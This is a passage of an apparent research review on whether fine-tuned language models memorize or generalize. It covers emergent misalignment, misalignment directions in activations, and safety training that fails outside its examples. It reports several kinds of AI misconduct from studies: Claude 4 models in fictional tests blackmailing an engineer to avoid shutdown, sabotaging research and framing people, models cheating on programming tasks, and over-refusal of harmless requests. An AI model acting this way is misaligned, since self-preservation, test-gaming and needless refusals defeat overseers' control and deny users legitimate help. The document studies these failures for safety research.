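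Across a group of networks, a pattern can help predict which rule a network will use because the same training runs tend to produce both. Li and colleagues compare this to the genetic link between red hair and people's response to painkillers, which doesn't require hair color to affect pain. Within one model, the training history is the same for every answer, so it cannot explain why one answer is right and another wrong. To tell them apart, it makes sense to check whether the computation that usually produces right answers took place.

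The interventions also differed. Li and colleagues flattened all attention at once, while Huang and colleagues swapped one intermediate result between real inputs and checked for a specific change in the answer. If one kind of ablation fails to explain a behavior, we can infer little from that about what a more precise intervention would find.

A predictive marker could be enough to decide whether to release a model, but a developer who wanted to repair the model would also need the causal explanation. For example, strengthening the sign-matching heads because they accompany nesting would probably have made the networks nest less.

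### One large model and no list of rules

Li and colleagues could validate their marker because they had hundreds of comparable networks and knew which strings would distinguish the rules. An auditor of a large language model usually has neither.

One response is to find a marker of poor generalization in small models and apply it to large ones. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that those with overly compressed representations of each class were less useful for classifying new kinds of objects. They then applied this finding to public ImageNet models, each available in an older version and a newer, more accurate one. Their geometric measures correctly predicted which version would do better on a new dataset in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the version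 with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time across all the models.

That contrast overstates the value of the markers. According to the published scores, always choosing the older version would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons. The finding also did not hold for corrupted images, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. The researchers trained a new readout for each new dataset, so they measured how useful the representations could be, not which rule the original network would follow.

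Another response is to compare the circuits a single model uses on different inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers. For each subtask, Sun ranked the connections between components of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model by how much they mattered, then compared the rankings across subtasks. The model used noticeably different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first or second, although the order doesn't change the sum. Its accuracy also differed between such pairs of subtasks, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points.

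An auditor could similarly compare the circuits a model uses when it refuses to help with theft from offices and with theft from cars. If the circuits differed, the auditor would have a reason to test further. The auditor could conclude less from similar circuits, since a shortcut could produce them too.

The interpretation of an internal feature can be as ambiguous as the behavior it is meant to explain. Lee, Liu and colleagues (*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, 2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to these people might represent "doctor" or "male", and no training example can show which. They recommend testing an interpretation on inputs that preserve the proposed mechanism but break the competing shortcuts. To design such inputs for refusal, someone would first have to suspect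 the office shortcut.

Evidence from larger systems is mixed. *Tri-Info* (2026) reports that using internal representations did not help detect robot-control models' failures on familiar tasks, but raised the average detection score on unfamiliar tasks from 0.794 to 0.865. Adding five more measures to the original three barely changed the score on familiar tasks and lowered it to 0.74 on unfamiliar ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes on a production language model had trouble with long texts and multi-turn conversations.

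*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that tests such predictions on strong mathematical reasoning models. Participants receive a model, an olympiad-level problem it has solved and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will also solve the changed versions. In the organizers' early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right about 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty was right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The competition simplifies the task, since participants know what kind of change to expect and every problem has a correct answer that mathematicians can check.

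## Telling whether a fine-tuned trait is narrow or broad

The same fine-tuning data can fit both narrow and broad rules. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment, broad harmful behavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset. The data fit both "write insecure code" and "do harm", and some of the model's answers matched the broader rule. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts a control experiment in which the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the broad effect largely disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot explain the effect.

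Researchers can use emergent misalignment as a controlled test of how far a trained disposition spreads, because they know exactly which domain the training data covered. Unlike in most settings, memorization is preferable here, because a model that had only memorized its insecure training code would be less dangerous than one that generalized from it.

An auditor might want to forecast how broadly a fine-tuned trait will spread or diagnose how broadly it already has. A forecast uses the training data and the base model (here, the model before fine-tuning, even if it can already follow instructions). A diagnosis examines the fine-tuned model and can use the changes that training made.

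### Measuring the spread

Most studies ask the fine-tuned model a small set of open questions and have another language model grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A coherent answer with an alignment score below 30 counts as misaligned. The result depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports that the model from Betley and colleagues gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48.

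Whether a trait looks narrow or broad also depends on the grading instructions. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) applied two sets of instructions to the same 547,156 answers about medicine and do-it-yourself projects. 25.4% of the answers were graded unsafe under one set and 4.3% under the other.

A single rate also doesn't show which behaviors changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), excluding test questions from the training domain. The usual eight-question rate tracked the average change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But two fine-tuned models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on at least one behavior,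 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of zero on the eight questions but raised discrimination by 0.18.

Susceptibility varied widely between models. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two are the newest models in the study, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method had little effect on Qwen3.8's unusual architecture.

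### A narrow and a broad solution to the same data

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (ICLR 2026) asked why training produces a broad solution when a narrow one would also fit the data. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

To get a narrow solution, the researchers penalized changes to the model's output probabilities on questions from other domains. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They had first tried diluting the bad advice with good advice from other domains, which worked much worse. The broad trait still appeared when a sixth of the data was bad advice, and once it disappeared, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

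With both solutions available, the researchers could compare them in two ways:

- **Efficiency** is how low the training loss gets for a given size of the weights that fine-tuning added. They rescaled these weights to many sizes and measured the loss at each. The broad solution reached a lower loss, usually with smaller weights.
- **Stability** is how slowly the loss rises under random disturbance. They replaced the added weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise orthogonal to x, and increased ε. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in every comparison.

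The narrow models became broadly misaligned when training continued without the penalty. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution without such a penalty by varying the learning rate schedule while training on risky financial advice. They found no run that was meaningfully better aligned on other questions at the same or lower training loss.

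Varma and colleagues used a similar notion of efficiency to explain grokking, where the correct rule for addition was more efficient than memorized answers. Here, the more efficient solution is general harmfulness. Efficiency may therefore help predict which solution training will reach, but not whether that solution is the intended one.

Memorization produced a narrow trait in one of Soligo and colleagues' experiments. They trained models repeatedly on about four examples when using the smallest trainable add-on to the weights, and on 15 to 25 when using a larger one. However, some of these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

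Comparing two solutions requires training both, which an auditor usually cannot do. An easier test is to scale up the weights that fine-tuning added. Some models trained with a weaker penalty gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers did this. The broad trait was present but too weak to show. Models trained with a stronger penalty gave no misaligned answers even after scaling. Anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning could try this, but they would still need questions that would reveal the trait.

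### Traces of narrow training

Fine-tuning on narrow data also changes a model's activations on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) ran models on 10,000 ordinary web texts before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the difference in a middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens, then translated each average into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

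They gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. With five questions per model, the agent identified the general aim of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the internal results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they changed the fine-tuned model's activation only along the direction of its average difference from the base model, setting it to the base model's value. In three models trained on documents containing false facts, this raised the loss on the training documents. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in two of the models and raised it slightly in the third.

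The first result is weak evidence of overfitting, because removing almost anything useful a model has learned would raise its training loss. The improvement on ordinary text is stronger evidence, since it suggests that the model favors the topic even where it doesn't belong. But always favoring a topic is different from storing individual documents, so this kind of overfitting is not memorization in the sense used here.

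Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the traces. One ordinary text for every ten training documents reduced them considerably, and with equal numbers the agent could no longer reliably tell what a model had been trained on. The added text also made models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers ran the overfitting and mixing tests only on false-fact models, so the results may not carry over to emergent misalignment.

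A readable trace shows what the training data were about, not how far the trait spreads. The financial-advice model was broadly misaligned, yet its trace pointed to finance. The absence of a trace doesn't show how far a trait spreads either. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which affects nearly everything a model does.

### The dispute over a shared misalignment direction

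If all broadly misaligned models changed internally in the same way, an auditor could look for that change without knowing the training data. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues proposed that such models share a direction in their activations, which they found by comparing a misaligned model's average activations with the original model's. According to Nadaf's review, the directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

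Other studies support some kind of shared structure:

- Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many features of which only a few are active at once. They found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and can predict whether a model will show it.
- Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared versions of one model trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Three attention heads ranked among the five most important in all three versions. When the researchers replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the original model's, misalignment fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one.
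- Nadaf looked for the structure before any harmful fine-tuning. The 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers after being told that the speaker was reckless or careful, and the differences in activations defined a small set of directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. Adding them to the original model raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4%.

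Nadaf's result is the best evidence that training draws on something already present in the model, because Nadaf chose the directions in advance. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was trained on, so they may be needed to represent any bad adviser, narrow or broad. Removing them after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so a model that has learned the trait can express it in other ways.

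*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) argues that the shared direction depends on the format of the training data. The paper repeats the comparison with datasets that contained code as well as advice. The table gives average cosine similarities between the directions from pairs of fine-tuned models.

| Model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
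| Olmo | bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered that rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

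Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of data. Haseeb and Tahir used medical, financial and sports advice, all of it given in answer to people asking what to do. The high similarities that Li and colleagues reproduced are also between conversational datasets. Their results count against a single universal direction, but not against a larger shared structure. The directions Nadaf found before fine-tuning overlapped strongly across four domains, including code. This overlap shows that reckless speakers are represented similarly across those domains, but not that training on code and training on advice change a model in the same way.

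*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that directions transfer between four model families, but better one way than the other. Its measure separated a model trained on insecure code from the original with 99.6% accuracy. For a control model trained the same way on secure code, accuracy was 50%, no better than chance.

For now, finding a known misalignment direction in a model is a reason to investigate it further, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the model is safe, unless the detector has worked on models with similar training data.

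### Forecasting from the base model

Li and colleagues offer an alternative to the shared direction. They argue that harmful behavior spreads to prompts that the base model already represents as similar to the training prompts. They tested this in 12 combinations of model and dataset:

1. They ran the base model on the training prompts and averaged its activations at the last token of each prompt.
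2. For each of 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, they computed the distance from that average, defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity.
3. They fine-tuned the model and had a language model score how harmful its answers to the 822 prompts were.
4. They sorted the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's distance with its average score.

The closer a group was to the training data, the more harmful the answers were. The rank correlation averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning. Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in the harmless queries that a model refused.

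The figure of −0.73 overstates how well one could predict a single answer, because it comes from the best layer in each case and averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts. In three of the four datasets (all but insecure code), prompts near the training data were also more open-ended, which may itself leave more room for harmful answers. Adding a few random tokens to a question could considerably change how harmful the answer was, but this change had almost no correlation with distance (−0.06 to −0.12).

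A more basic limit is that the distance depends only on the prompts, so a dataset of good answers to the same medical questions would produce exactly the same distances. The method therefore predicts where behavior will change, but someone must judge separately whether the change will be harmful.

Zhang and colleagues found that results on individual questions were also predictable, but less so. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in the fine-tuned models' scores across questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in a synthetic setting, bad behavior spread further from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned poorly.

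Nadaf tried to predict misalignment from the direction of the first training step. A step on insecure code favored misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code labeled as educational, but a step on ordinary chat favored them more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on educational code gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on insecure code. A developer who used this measure to screen datasets might have rejected the ordinary chat.

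In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on a much wider range of traits. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained separate models on individual values, then measured how each model's support for the other values changed, using dilemmas in which two values called for different actions. If support for a value rose from a to a′, its score was (a′ − a)/(1 − a), the share of the possible improvement that was achieved. For example, a rise from 60% to 80% scores 0.5.

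To predict these scores, they used different methods to compute how similar two values were and compared the rankings. The results cover four models and two training methods.

| Basis for comparing two values | Rank correlation with actual spread |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions of the values | 0.05 |
| Text of example answers for and against each value | about 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Best method using activations | 0.45 |
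| Ceiling for any symmetric measure | 0.89 |

The ceiling is below 1 because training on value A may affect value B more than the reverse, while a similarity score is the same in both directions. The comparison with descriptions overstates the value of activations, because most of the improvement over 0.05 came from using examples of behavior, which requires no access to the model's internals. Activations added a smaller but statistically reliable gain, and even the best forecast was far below the ceiling.

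A forecaster can also read the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how strongly and broadly each dataset encouraged bad behavior. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often the type of failure usually appears and how often the base model already showed it. The system reached an AUC of 0.80 when predicting which failures would increase for new datasets and stronger models than those used to build it. Leading language models asked to make the prediction directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with Li and colleagues' or Liu and colleagues' correlations, but a forecast from activations should have to beat the system on the same task.

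### Predicting spread from behavior in the training domain

A fine-tuned model's behavior in its training domain may be enough to predict its behavior in other domains. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, using many training settings, and measured how often the trait appeared in that domain and in others. For each pair of domains, the relationship between the two rates was close to linear after a probit transformation.

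This transformation, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The line is

Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain).

The slopes for training on medical advice and testing on do-it-yourself advice ranged from 0.56 to 0.70, depending on the grader. Suppose β is 0.6 and, for illustration, α is −0.5.

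| Rate in training domain | Transformed | 0.6 × transformed − 0.5 | Predicted rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.27 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |

With all five models pooled, the line explained at least 90% of the variation for each of the 14 main pairs of domains. Predicting a new model is harder. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and tested it on the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe answers. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the new model's average. For unsafe answers, R² was below 0 in 7 of the 50 tests. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits.

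Common ways of limiting what a model learns, such as stronger weight decay or fewer trainable weights, did not change the line much. They mostly moved a model along it, so the trait spread less only because the model had also learned it less well in the training domain.

Training only the last three layers did change the line for unsafe answers. The slope from medical to do-it-yourself advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for training only the first three layers. The researchers also compared pairs of early-layer and late-layer models with nearly equal rates in the training domain. When both models showed the trait in that domain at least half the time, the late-layer model had the lower rate elsewhere in 94.4% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 percentage points. Including models that had learned the trait less well reduced the median difference to 2 points.

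This fits loosely with the finding that late layers in image classifiers are mostly responsible for memorizing wrong labels, but Mukherjee and colleagues do not know why depth matters. Adding an unsafe direction to the activations had the greatest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The layers where a trait is easiest to trigger are therefore a poor guide to how training different layers affects its spread.

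The line has two weaknesses. Fitting it requires results from other models already tested in the second domain, so it cannot show that a trait has spread to a domain nobody thought to test. It also assumes ordinary training. Soligo and colleagues' narrow model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time, from which the line in the table would predict a rate of about 39% elsewhere, but it gave no misaligned answers to general questions. An internal measure would be most valuable if it could identify such exceptions.

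### When the trait is a good one

Developers also train models on traits such as honesty, hoping the traits will generalize beyond the training examples. This training fails if the trait stays narrow, so testers must look for missing good behavior instead of added bad behavior. This is harder because models already behave well on most simple questions. Liu and colleagues used dilemmas partly for this reason, since a value is easiest to see when it conflicts with another.

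Training a good trait can also have unwanted effects. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Developers therefore have to measure the effect on other values as well as how far the intended one spreads. Liu and colleagues' forecasts may help developers choose which values to train. Models trained on sets of values with more similar internal representations tended to be more robust to adversarial prompts.

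Evidence about harmful traits may not apply to good ones. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behavior with a few hundred harmless examples, but the model had behaved well before the harmful fine-tuning, so the examples may have brought back an old disposition instead of spreading a new one. Bad traits also differ in how widely they spread. Sycophancy appeared about as often in new domains as in the training domain, whether the researchers trained early or late layers.

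Training only late layers to contain harmful side effects may also limit the spread of the skills a developer wants the model to learn. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, its improvements carried over less to other kinds of text and other languages if they trained later layers.

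## Safety training that fits its examples too closely

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in unrelated domains. Developers have also seen the opposite problem, where safety training worked in the settings they applied it to but failed elsewhere. They mostly found these failures by looking at the models' outputs. Only the studies of refusals described below also examined the models' internals.

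### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models acted as agents in these tests, using tools such as email to pursue a goal, but nearly all of their safety training had consisted of conversations without tools.

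The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behavior by mistake, other training might have caused it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the models to fall back on what they had learned from internet text, including stories about dangerous AI. They now favor the third explanation, partly because further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehavior. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved less when the AI in the story was named Claude, so its good behavior apparently depended in part on the name.

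Changing the format of training conversations also helped. The researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to conversations containing harmful requests, without changing the requests themselves. They also made the system prompts (the developer's instructions to the model) longer and more varied. Mixing these conversations into training gave a small but significant improvement on the agentic tests. Unused tools should make no difference to a model that has learned to avoid harm in any format. But the experiment does not separate the effect of the tools from that of the new system prompts.

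In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between conversation and agentic tasks in two open models. Before safety training, the models misbehaved in 68% and 54% of agentic tests. After fine-tuning on short conversations that included written reasoning, the rates fell to 48% and 14%. With much more of the same conversational data, the second model's rate approached zero.

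OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored access to some users.

### Training on scenarios like the test

Anthropic's obvious remedy was to train on scenarios like those in the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated such scenarios, collected Claude's responses, and kept about 10,000 in which it behaved well. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its rate of misbehavior over three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

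| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehavior on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with reasoning about values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model behaved well in all the training scenarios, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from how it explained its choices. To get these explanations, the researchers added instructions about values to the system prompt while generating responses, then deleted the instructions before training. Results were similar when the datasets contained equal numbers of transcripts.

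Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in held-out automated audits, which cover many other situations. The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes visible misbehavior that could help reveal the broader problem.

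The advice data differed much more from the tests, because a user faced the dilemma instead of the AI, and the model only gave advice. Yet it matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much data, and it produced the best overall score on the wider assessment.

Using unfamiliar data was not enough on its own. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without that final rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The researchers believe the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, but they tested this explanation only by measuring behavior.

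Optimizing safety training against several benchmarks also helps it generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, in small language models. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. When they optimized for three to five benchmarks per problem, the top method for each of the ten problems also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

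The scoring rule contributed to this. For each benchmark, the researchers computed the share of the distance to a perfect score that a method had covered, then took the geometric mean, so a trick that works on only some of the benchmarks scores zero. For example, a method that covers 90% of the distance on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%.

### Reciting a constitution and following it

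Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, including invented articles, podcast transcripts and stories. A model could learn to recite such material without acting on it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared experimental models on factual recall of the constitution, answers to open-ended questions about values, and the rate of blackmail. Models with better recall also tended to answer the values questions better and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content" rather than simply memorizing the text.

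The correlation supports a weaker conclusion. The models trained on different amounts of text and slightly different kinds of documents. More text could improve recall through repetition and separately reduce blackmail by providing many examples of well-behaved AIs. Both measures would then improve together even if what the models recalled had no effect on how they acted.

The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% after training on a large set of documents and stories is better evidence against pure recitation, because the constitution does not directly mention such scenarios. But it does not show that the models use the text they can recite. To test that, researchers could compare models with equal amounts of training, or delete the recited text from the weights, as Merullo and colleagues did with memorized passages, and check whether the good behavior remains.

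Two other findings suggest that a model can recall facts without fully acting on them. Reinforcement learning improved factual recall but not scores on the open-ended questions, and the researchers cannot fully explain why. Models also learned facts about Claude's values that they did not fully apply to themselves. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

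The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can also determine which rule it learns from the same examples. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations expressing preferences about cheese. One set of documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred cheaper options in art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the cheese conversations contributed to the result even though they were consistent with both values.

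In the agentic tests, combining such documents with conversational fine-tuning reduced misbehavior to 5% and 7%, and neither method alone reduced it nearly as much. After training on documents that stated rules without reasons, one model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding the reasons behind the rules reduced this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead reduced it to 12%.

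### How far good behavior spread at OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a less encouraging result for training on documents. Midtraining is a stage between the initial training on internet text and later fine-tuning. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions and another on the same number of documents about AIs choosing bad ones. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, without any safety training.

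The differences shrank as the tests became less like the documents. On the multiple-choice questions used to generate the documents, the copies ranked as expected: the one trained on good AIs came first and the one trained on bad AIs came last. The differences were smaller on questions from a textbook. In conversations, the two document-trained copies scored about the same on most tests, and on one benchmark the copy trained on bad AIs did better. In agentic tasks, the average scores of all three copies were statistically indistinguishable.

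This conflicts with Anthropic's results less than it seems. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's copy trained on documents about good AIs did better than the copy trained on documents about bad AIs. OpenAI's documents also described particular choices, while Anthropic's discussed a whole set of principles. Li and colleagues found that documents worked best when fine-tuning on good behavior followed, so OpenAI's documents may have had less effect because little such fine-tuning came after them.

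Good behavior spread much further when OpenAI rewarded it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its scores declined significantly on three tests.

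The researchers then limited the new data to health conversations. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Memorizing medical answers could not have produced these improvements. The conversations alone could not have produced them either, because rewarding ordinary helpfulness on the full set of conversations did not significantly improve the model's score on any of ten representative tests.

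Part of the improvement may come from greater caution. The model trained on all the traits refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment tests and 2.7% of everyday requests, while the ordinary model refused 13.2% and 1.5%. Refusals do not explain the whole effect, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only prompts that neither model refused. Its average gain was smaller on tests built from real user data, at 3.6 points.

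Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests may depend on a shared tendency, such as honesty. A health conversation and a programming task, for example, can both depend on honesty despite their different subjects. If so, the results show that honesty generalizes across subjects, but they are weaker evidence about situations that require some other trait. The study based these results on outputs, so it does not establish whether a common internal feature was responsible.

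### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

In the refusal experiment by Xue and colleagues, a model learned to refuse harmless questions about filing cabinets. The researchers tried to fix this by replacing the harmless half of the training data, about 22,000 ordinary instructions, with 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training requests, each with a helpful answer.

| Result in the fine-tuned Llama 3 model | With ordinary instructions | With harmless rewrites |
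|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math problems refused | 96% | 1% |
| Database queries refused | 99% | 5% |
| Harmless requests from a jailbreak benchmark refused | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful requests answered (largest test set) | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The ordinary instructions probably left an easy shortcut, because they differed from the harmful requests in subject and style as well as in harm. The model could therefore fit both sets without detecting harm. Each rewrite is nearly identical to a harmful request except that it is harmless, which makes that shortcut much less useful. The new rule was still far too broad, as the remaining 56% shows, and the model also answered more harmful requests than before.

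This experiment is stronger evidence for the shortcut than the study's comparison of representations, in which refused harmless queries were closer to the harmless rewrites than answered ones were. We would expect that result even if shared wording did not contribute to the refusals. The Llama 2 model in the comparison also refused about 95% of the rewrites, and activations at the end of a prompt can already reflect the coming refusal, so a refused query and a rewrite may look similar because the model is about to refuse both. Measuring the similarities before fine-tuning would avoid this problem. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* did this when predicting where harmful behavior would spread.

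A shared refusal signal does not show which kind of refusal a model is making. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions a model could not answer, such as those about invented people. They paired each query with a similar one the model should answer and measured how the activations differed. In six models, the average differences for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Signals specific to safety or missing knowledge became clearer in later layers.

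### When refusal wording passes for safety

Developers often add a separate classifier that checks whether a language model's response is harmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that such classifiers can label a response safe because it is worded like a refusal, even when it also contains harmful content.

The cause appears to be how developers build the training data. They often collect safe responses from models that refuse harmful requests and harmful responses from models that comply, so very few examples combine refusal wording with harmful content. In one widely used dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "harmless". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful". A classifier can fit such labels almost perfectly by recognizing refusals.

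The researchers added refusal wording to harmful responses without changing anything else. The most affected classifier then changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for 38% of the harmful responses in one test set, compared with 0.7% when they added neutral sentences instead. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe responses changed their verdicts in about 5% of cases, close to their rates for neutral sentences.

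To find the components responsible, Feng and colleagues then gave every attention head and neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches on 300 examples of the error, along with examples of correct behavior. Turning off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components lowered the average error rate in seven classifiers from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also reduced errors on other datasets and when the refusal wording appeared elsewhere in the response. The classifiers still recognized genuine refusals nearly as well, which suggests that the shortcut relies partly on separate components.

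Because the researchers intervened on the components, this is much stronger internal evidence than the similarities between refused queries. However, some of the improvement may have occurred because the edited classifiers became somewhat more likely to call any response harmful. On the same test set, they caught more harmful responses on average, but their overall accuracy score, which also penalizes false alarms, did not rise. The method also required examples of the error, so someone had to suspect the shortcut before searching for its components.

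### Between stored examples and the intended rule

These failures are hard to describe as either memorization or generalization. For example, *ACTR* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, used a training method that made models safer in Swahili, Javanese, Bulgarian and Vietnamese, none of which appeared in the training data. The paper concludes that the models learned safety behavior independent of language instead of memorizing refusal patterns for each one. The result is evidence against separate refusal patterns for each language, but a model that refuses every request about offices could pass the same test, because a translated request still mentions an office.

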